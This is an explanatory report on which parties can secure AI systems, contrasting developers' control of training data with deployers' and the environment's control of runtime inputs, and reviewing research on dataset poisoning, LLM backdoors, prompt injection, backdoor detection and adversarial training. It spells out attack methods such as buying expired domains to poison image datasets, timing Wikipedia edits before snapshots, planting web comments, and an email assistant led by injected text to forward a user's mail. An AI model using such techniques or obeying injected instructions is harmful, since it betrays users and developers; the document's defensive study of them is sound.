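# Who secures an AI system: developers' control of training data, and deployers' and the environment's control of inputs

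## Training data, runtime inputs and the parties who can act on each

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in data at two points. A developer first trains a model on a collection of examples, and the running system then takes in input from its cameras, users or connected documents. Tampering at either point can make the system fail, and the failures can look identical from outside. For example, an automated car might fail to stop at a junction because its software read the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Somebody may have added pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit" to the training images, or the training images may have been sound and somebody stuck tape on the sign.

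The crash is the same, but different people could have prevented it. The company that assembled the training images could have checked their labels, but not the tape, which was not there when it trained the model. A street crew could have removed the tape if someone had told them that it mattered. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks and defences, lists altered stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases.

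### From collection to use

Raw data leads to a decision by much the same path in a sign reader and a chatbot. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes this path as a line from data collection through storage and training to a model. The model is part of a larger system that turns inputs into decisions and decisions into actions, sometimes with a human who can accept or reject them.

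Collecting training data is mostly the job of the developer, the party that trains a model or builds the AI system (EU law says "provider", vehicle law "manufacturer"). Training data is the set of examples from which the training process sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It includes the smaller sets used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. The developer decides which sources to use and who labels them, but it rarely creates the material itself. Strangers write the web pages, and the people who built and decorated a street determine what a camera car films there. The training text for a large language model is also too long for any staff to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

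How a developer releases a model determines how much of its use the developer can see. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, so the host can see and filter its inputs. Others can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer seeing how they use it.

The deployer uses the system in its own product, service or organisation. It might be a taxi firm that runs automated cars, or a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model. The deployer of an assistant writes its standing instructions, connects it to databases and mailboxes, and decides what it may do without asking anyone. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when a carmaker trains its own sign reader and runs its own taxis. The two are more often separate organisations with generative AI, which produces text or images, than with predictive systems, which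 classify or score things. Vassilev and colleagues observe that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it.

A running system receives runtime inputs such as camera images, prompts, emails and web pages. Some come from the user, who may be typing a prompt or riding in the back seat of a self-driving car. The rest come from the environment, which means the surroundings the system reads, such as a street or the web, and the people who maintain or can alter them. On a street, those people include the city's sign crew and anyone who puts tape on a sign.

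### Attacks before and after training

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, classifies attacks by when they occur. Poisoning attacks corrupt the process that creates the system. Input attacks manipulate the finished system's inputs, so they work even against an accurate system whose data and code nobody has tampered with.

Data poisoning, the most direct form of poisoning attack, means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Comiter gives the example of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, so the model learns to identify Bob as Alice and the lock admits him. An attacker can also poison the data without access to the stored dataset. If one country is recording the radar signatures of another's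 aircraft to train a detector, the second country can alter its aircraft so that even accurate recordings are misleading.

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues identify BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Testing the model on images without the patch would not have exposed the backdoor.

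An input attack manipulates a runtime input to make a trained system err. Researchers also call this "evasion", and call the manipulated input an "adversarial example". In an example by Lohn, a common image classifier labelled a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall a castle, with 85.8% confidence. He then had a program make many tiny changes to the photograph, using openly published techniques. The two photographs looked alike to a human, but the classifier labelled the altered one a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. A single example shows that an attack can work but gives little evidence of how often, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result under stated test conditions.

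Prompt injection is an input attack in which a system follows, as an instruction, text that it should have treated only as data. For example, an email assistant might open a stranger's message that contains an instruction to forward certain other emails to an address the stranger controls, and then forward them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They call the email case indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the assistant through something it reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the overriding instruction. The distinction matters for responsibility because the user of an indirectly attacked system is often the victim of the attack.

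Comiter wrote before assistants of this kind were in wide use, and his typical input attack is a doctored sign or image. His distinction has otherwise held up. Vassilev and colleagues still divide attacks into those at training and those at deployment, and still describe designing accurate models that resist evasion as an open problem. Comiter proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, mandatory for government and high-risk private uses, under which organisations would assess the risk of attack before building a system, secure their data and models, and prepare a response.

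### What the attacker has to control

The NIST catalogue's list of attacker capabilities sorts attackers by what they control. This makes it the more useful part of the catalogue for working out who could have stopped an attack, since knowing when the attack happened is not enough.

Training data control is the ability to insert or modify training examples, and data poisoning depends on it. Testing data control, despite its name, is the ability to alter the samples that a deployed model receives, as the person with the tape does. Resource control, which is listed for generative AI, is the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material that a model takes in while running. Indirect prompt injection depends on it.

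Backdoors fall on both sides of Comiter's division, because the attacker normally has to plant the trigger in the training examples and then present it again to the running system. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that requires control of both training and testing data. The two steps help the defence slightly, because a developer may catch the poisoned examples and, if it does not, a deployer may still keep the trigger out.

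The list also includes query access, which lets an attacker send inputs to a model and study the outputs. Model control is the ability to change the model's parameters, which open weights permit and public fine-tuning services may permit. Source code control is control over the software that trains the model. Unlike these capabilities, the label limit restricts the attacker's control over labels. For example, people who upload a malicious file to a malware-sharing service choose the file, but antivirus tools assign its label.

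Some of these capabilities are harder to gain than others. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. They also warn that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use, for instance by buying web domains that appear on a dataset's list of addresses. These two statements are in tension, and the difficulty probably depends on whether the developer gathers its data from the open web. An attacker can gain resource control just by sending an email.

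Neither poisoning nor evasion requires breaking into the target system, as Lohn pointed out, so ordinary computer security covers only part of the problem. It can still protect models and datasets from theft. Comiter wanted organisations to guard both because a stolen copy of either makes input attacks easier to design. This protection is weak for cars, because an attacker can buy one to get at the model, which is kept on board because a reply from a distant data centre could come too late.

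### Four powers of control

Defenders' control comes apart too, into four powers: choosing the data, inspecting it, refusing it, and repairing the damage after an attack.

Choosing means deciding what a system learns from or what it meets in use. A developer chooses datasets, and a deployer chooses whether an assistant reads incoming email. Inspecting means examining the data before the system acts on it, though someone with access to the data may still miss problems. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult to detect.

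Refusing data can mean keeping it out or declining to act on it. In Lohn's version of the stop sign example, the car's vision software misreads the sign as a 45 mph limit, but the car may still stop because its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or because its instructions forbid it to cross a blind intersection at high speed. A developer can also exclude whole classes of input by narrowing the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself.

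Repair depends heavily on where the tampering happened. A developer can respond to a poisoning attack by tracing the malicious examples, removing them and retraining the model, but someone has to go to a tampered street sign to fix it. Comiter wanted police to respond to attacks on signs as they do to a broken traffic light, but faster, because a driverless car would run the sign before its passengers could intervene.

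The tables below show who usually holds each power. Particular products and contracts will shift some of the entries.

Powers over training data:

| Party | Choose | Inspect | Refuse | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes: selects sources and labellers | Yes, but not item by item at web scale | Yes: filters examples, drops sources | Yes: removes examples and retrains |
| Deployer | Only data it adds by fine-tuning | Only data it adds | Can reject a whole model, not the examples behind it | Can redo its own fine-tuning or switch models |
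| User | Only where the developer trains on user data | No | Sometimes: can withhold own data | No: can report faults |
| Environment | Indirectly: creates or alters what developers collect | Own material only | Sometimes: can withhold material from collection | Can correct the source, not a model already trained on it |

Powers over runtime inputs:

| Party | Choose | Inspect | Refuse | Repair |
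|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little: can limit the kinds of input or the driving conditions | Hosted model: yes. Open-weight model: no | Can build in filters and cross-checks, which others may remove from an open-weight model | Can update the model or filters, not the sign or web page |
| Deployer | Yes, for sources it connects and places it operates | Yes, where it logs and monitors | Yes: filters inputs, limits what the system may do | Can disconnect a source and reverse some actions |
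| User | Own prompts, files and tasks | Own prompts; may miss text hidden in a page | Can withhold access and sometimes override an action | Can stop the system and report the fault |
| Environment | Yes: decides what a sign, page or email contains | Yes, for what it maintains | Can restrict who posts or who has access | Yes: replaces the sign, deletes the page |

The developer's position changes most between the tables. It has every power over training data, though its power to inspect that data is the weakest. It keeps a good deal of power over runtime inputs if it hosts the model, but very little once others have downloaded the parameters. The environment gains the power that the developer loses, but "environment" includes parties with opposite aims. For example, a stranger who writes a malicious email and a city that puts up a sign both choose inputs to the system.

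A party that can change an input may also not know when it needs to. A city can replace any sign it owns, but its staff have no particular reason to know which pieces of tape will mislead a camera. The developer is more likely to know this, but it has no crew on the street. Comiter said that police officers would need training to recognise that harmless-looking graffiti may be an attack.

The claim to test is that developers hold more of these powers over training data than over runtime inputs, and that duties to secure AI systems should fall on whoever holds the powers. The developers' advantage could be smaller than the tables suggest. If inspection at web scale finds very little, developers who choose the data are still trusting strangers, and if a host sees nearly every input, it may have about as much control over inputs as over training data. Whether duties should follow powers is a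 judgement, and the car at the junction is a hard case for it. The city can remove the tape from the sign, which the developer cannot do, but the developer can build a car that brakes for crossing traffic even if its camera misreads the sign. Each has a power that would have prevented the crash, so the principle gives each of them a duty but doesn't settle how much either may rely on the other.

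## What developers control in training data

A developer makes most of its decisions about training data before anyone else can use the model. It chooses sources, crawls or licenses them, filters and deduplicates the material, has people label some of it, trains the model and tests the result. It can run checks at each step, but tampered material can get past any of them.

### The pipeline, step by step

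The choice of sources limits how much a developer can know about its data. A carmaker that records its own footage knows who drove, where and when. A developer that licenses an archive has a named supplier to question. Much of the text for large language models comes from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of crawled pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an openly published training collection, and all of the documents in two other collections.

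Graf and colleagues estimated how much of what a stranger posts in a comment section would survive the next steps, crawling and text extraction. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short question-and-answer pairs. The extraction software, which removes menus and other text outside the main content, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. An attacker could not use advertisements this way, because their content never appears in the plain text that the crawler produces.

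Filtering is the developer's main chance to reject data. Dolma 3's filters apply fixed rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses, then discard pages that do not look like English, and finally discard pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. The table below applies the rates that Graf and colleagues measured to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
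|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of poisoning attempts therefore reach the training set. The filters remove most pages, whether or not they are poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters screen for poor writing and score each page as a whole, so a good article raises the score of a page with a planted paragraph under it. These rates come from a simulation with one open pipeline, and the private crawlers and filters of the large AI companies may do better or worse.

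Deduplication made no difference in this pipeline, although it removes repeated text and should catch an attacker who posts the same message everywhere. It compared whole pages, and presumably missed the repeated comments because the articles above them differed. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to shift a model's beliefs kept their meaning.

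People label training data by naming the objects in an image or by writing and ranking answers for a chatbot. A developer can give the same item to several people and compare their labels, but this catches careless workers more easily than an attacker who submits well-formed examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested automatic screening on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset, using three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training material.

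During training, the developer can log the data used and periodically save copies of the model. The logs and copies help the developer trace a problem later but reveal little by themselves. Testing comes last and misses a backdoor unless a test happens to contain the trigger, such as the BadNets patch.

### Why later parties cannot take over this work

A deployer has less information than the developer at every step. It sees the outputs of a hosted model or the parameters of an open-weight model, but rarely the training data. Even where a developer publishes its data, a bank or taxi firm is unlikely to search billions of web pages. The deployer's tests are no better than the developer's at exposing a backdoor, and it has fewer clues about what the trigger might be.

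The damage is also in the parameters, mixed in with everything useful the model learned, so it can't be removed by deleting a file. A deployer could keep the trigger out of its inputs only if it knew what the trigger was.

Developers are also better placed than deployers to repair a poisoned model. A developer that retrains a hosted model protects every deployer at once; otherwise, each deployer has to discover the problem alone. But retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay poisoned until the people running them replace them.

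So developers are the right people to secure training data. How well they can do this depends on how easily outsiders can add material to the data, how much material an attack requires, and whether anyone can detect the effects afterwards.

### Poisoning web-scale datasets

Research on poisoning used to assume that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two cheap ways an outsider could gain that ability.

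Split-view poisoning, named by Carlini and colleagues, exploits the way developers share large image datasets. Copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage developers from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can serve a different picture at the old address, under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries each. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.1% of its images, because collection had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

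To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image as they intended 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. One domain looked suspicious, but it belonged to a reseller serving advertisements.

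The second route, frontrunning, exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in it for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing anything themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They conceded that limits on editing and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

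Their remedy for split-view poisoning was a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the downloader discards any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Checking hashes stops the attack completely, but it also discards pictures that have only been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original download, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed randomising the order of the snapshot, or delaying its release while trusted editors revert bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the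 share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%.

Adoption after that was patchy, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Checking a hash also requires a trustworthy original, which a fresh crawl of the web doesn't have. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied pose this problem because the poison is already on the page when the crawler first arrives. The researchers suggest that developers strip out comment sections or filter them separately, give less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in, and compare successive crawls of the same page. Website owners could also require a login. WordPress, a publishing platform, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so its default settings, which are part of the environment, may matter as much here as any one developer's filters.

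### A near-constant number of documents

An attacker who can add text to the training data still needs to add enough to affect the model. In earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran what it called the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date.

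The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and some of the smaller models also saw half or double that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The intended backdoor was harmless. It would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

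Souly and colleagues found that their attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250. The largest model was as easy to poison as the smallest, though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean data. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the increase for triggered outputs exceeded 200.

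The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the larger model what 250 did to the smaller one. Because 250 were enough for both, adding clean data gives a developer little protection against this backdoor.

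Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted one, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse harmful requests without it. For the Llama model, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The Llama model also behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tries a similar phrase may not detect the backdoor.

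Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters. The NIST catalogue cites 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. At that scale, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000004% of the data, and any claim that they would still work is an extrapolation. The pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or switch languages, and only the fine-tuning experiments tested harmful behaviour. The experiments also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

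*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from a poisoned pretraining dataset survived three clean stages of post-training, which ended with an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Graf and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of poison, text recommending one company over another, persisted much less. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning on clean data. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 40% of the effect remained.

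Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, dispute that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant for fine-tuning. They told one model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest, but those models still picked up the preference. In these experiments, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. General damage to a model also seems to depend on the percentage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, though it did not measure backdoors.

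These results may differ because ordinary training data contains many examples that compete with a broad preference or with general corruption, but almost none that involve a rare trigger. Adding more of it would then dilute the first two kinds of poison but do little to dilute a backdoor. This cannot be the whole explanation, since clean training did weaken one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the explanation further. In its fine-tuning experiments on small models, adding clean examples of the same kind made a fixed amount of poison more effective.

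Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion rate with the threshold of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. Automated posting could cover that many. But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents used to establish the threshold averaged 1,680 tokens. Neither experiment shows that 250 short comments would be enough, so the estimate is best read as a lower bound on the attacker's work.

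### Finding and removing backdoors

Filtering for poison before training is hard even for a defender who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their fine-tuning data. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. None of the defences reliably stopped the transfer. The attacker had a large advantage, though, because every example in the main datasets came from the poisoned source. Results also varied widely across three further models, with the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite ranging from 6% to 96%.

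Developers can instead examine the trained model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner has a model generate text without a prompt and relies on fragments of the memorised trigger appearing in it. This method suits fixed-phrase triggers better than vague ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a trigger would surface this way, using a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger.

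Other methods have similar gaps. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers a defender who has a model's weights but not its training data. Testing candidate strings and ranking them by their effect recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but this requires the trigger to be among the candidates. Three automated search methods never found the trigger and instead found strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

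In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The test used two small models, each with a few hundred million parameters. When the attacker trained the backdoor to hide from the method, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network in all eight models. It no longer ranked first overall, so the method as written missed it.

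A defender can also watch for a backdoor to activate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. It also cites a training method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

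Most of these tools need the model's weights. The deployer of an open-weight model can therefore run a scanner too, but the deployer of a hosted model has to rely on the host. The developer still has an advantage because it can check a suspicious result against the training data. None of the tools can certify a large model as clean, and the published tests used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

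### How often outsiders can reach the data

Experiments show what an attacker could do with access, but not how common that access is. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking which parts of a system outsiders could reach (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023).

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
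|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the running model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Outsiders could submit inputs about six times as often as they could reach the training data. Only 4.7% of respondents reported access to both training data and inputs, which a conventional backdoor requires. These figures are the most direct evidence that developers keep tighter control over training data than anyone keeps over inputs.

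The 6.6% refers only to the finished dataset, and an outsider may still be able to tamper with its sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used no public sources, but about 17% took more than half of their data from them. Of all respondents, 48.1% also fine-tuned models made by someone else, and so inherited whatever was in that developer's data.

Grosse and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming attackers have more access to training data than is realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, which few of the surveyed systems would have allowed. The criticism was fair in 2023, but Souly and colleagues have since planted backdoors with far less than 1% of the training data, so limited access poses a greater risk than the survey suggested. The survey also left out people who worked only with tools such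 as ChatGPT. It therefore describes companies that build or adapt their own models better than it describes the many that now deploy a large developer's chatbot.

### Provenance records and signed datasets

If inspection misses most poison, a developer can at least record where its data came from and make sure that nobody tampers with it afterwards. These are the core recommendations of *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in May 2025 with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a provenance database that logs the data's origin and every later change, and that lets people add entries but not alter past ones. The original dataset should carry a digital signature, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.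 The guidance also adopts the hash checks and delayed snapshots that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

These measures guard against tampering after collection. A signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, so a file poisoned before then still has a valid signature. The records are more useful for repair, because a developer that learns of a bad source can use them to find everything it took from that source and identify the models trained on it.

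For crawled web pages, which have no trusted original, the guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. The guidance advises organisations without the resources to check crawled data to avoid it for now. It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. That advice predates Souly and colleagues' results, and a developer should not count on extra clean data to stop a backdoor with a rare trigger.

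The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Most of these are deployers, and NSA, CISA and FBI do not expect them to inspect the training data of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. The guidance tells them to seek assurances from the developer about the data's sources, and to consider requiring formal certification that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because this certification covers only known compromises, a developer can honestly certify data that contains poison it failed to find. The agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method for it. They would like developers to publish evidence, such as test results, of how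 well their filters work. A deployer could learn more from that evidence than from a certificate.

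## How far developers can protect a model against inputs they never see

A developer with perfectly clean training data still cannot stop anyone from putting tape on a stop sign or sending a malicious email. But the developer trains the parameters that determine how the model reacts, so it can try to make the model give the right answer even when someone tampers with the input. Researchers have measured this robustness most precisely for images, where they can write the goal as a formula.

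### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, set out the standard objective, which is equivalent to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

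The symbols are easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $f_{\theta}$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, so $f_{\theta}(x+\delta)$ is its answer to the altered image.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from $y$.
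- $\max$ picks the allowed change that does the most damage.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over examples from the training data $D$.
- $\min$ looks for the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only "no change".

Nobody can try every change in $S$, so the training program approximates the worst one. It changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the total change back into $S$ if it has left, and repeats this a few times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that, because of these extra steps, training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

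In their own experiments, $S$ contained every change that moved each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would struggle to notice such a change.

### How robust image models are

Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly while attack programs search $S$ for a change that causes an error. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a standard set of attacks. Its ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and 0.0% under attack. The table shows the leaderboard's best results as of 2026 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The table's ImageNet result, for larger photographs in a thousand classes, comes from Wang and colleagues.

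| Images | Largest change to a colour value (of 255) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training works. The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44.04%, achieved by a model published in 2018. But an attacker who stays within the benchmark's rules can still fool the best model on more than a quarter of its small images, and progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the leaderboard's most recent model dates from 2024.

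The scores are also upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest score under the standard attacks, 75.28%, ranks second on RobustBench because a more tailored attack cut its score to 73.10%. Four published methods near the bottom of the list score below 2%.

### Guessing the attack in advance

The developer has to choose $S$ before it knows what attackers will do. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet model only against faint changes spread over the whole picture. They then tested it against an attacker who could make a fixed total amount of change and concentrate it in a few pixels. Robust accuracy fell from 71.0% to 46.7%. Within that limit, the attacker could turn only about 25 of the picture's tens of thousands of pixels from black to white, while tape on a nearby sign can alter far more of the image.

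Protection carries over to some extent, but a developer can't count on it. The 46.7% was a record for a model that had never trained on such changes, and on another measure of size the model lost almost nothing, scoring 70.4%. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), however, reports weaker results for detectors that treat a program file as an image. One attack, PGD, slightly altered every pixel, and the other, MalGuise, changed a few parts of the program while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise, even with four times the allowed change per pixel. Calling a detector "robust" therefore means little unless the developer says which attacks it resists.

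### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at its normal job. It is hard to tell how much worse from most papers, because they compare robust models with one another. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design, and the best of them was only 0.39 points ahead. On CIFAR-100, the average gap was 14 points for the ten robust models that could be matched with an ordinary model of exactly the same design. The ImageNet figure may be an underestimate, because Bunzel used the ordinary models' scores from their original training recipes, and improved recipes exist.

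A rough calculation shows when a robust model is worth its 8.5-point loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong and the robust model gets 46.7% of them right, the average for the robust ImageNet models. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers have tampered with more than about 15% of all pictures, a share that hardly any deployer faces.

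But some errors do more harm than others, and an attacker chooses which ones to cause. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about accidents and attacks in general. Engineers can estimate accident rates from past data because the causes are fairly stable. An attacker who finds a fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may be able to trigger it every time. The 15% calculation is therefore a poor guide for a system that controls a door lock, though it is reasonable for one that sorts holiday photographs.

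Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by spending more on training. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and more data raised accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Their smallest model scored 73.0% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 52.5% under a PGD attack, while a larger one trained on over a billion web images scored 83.3% and 68.2%. Their record-holding model had a billion parameters and used about 12 times the computing power of the previous best. A large AI company may be able to afford that, but a small firm that makes a sign reader will probably have to accept more of the loss.

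### Instructions and material in one stream

Defining $S$ is much harder for a language model than for an image model. An image model's developer can at least set a limit on how much each pixel may change, but an attacker who writes an email can phrase an instruction in any way, in any language, and put it anywhere in the message.

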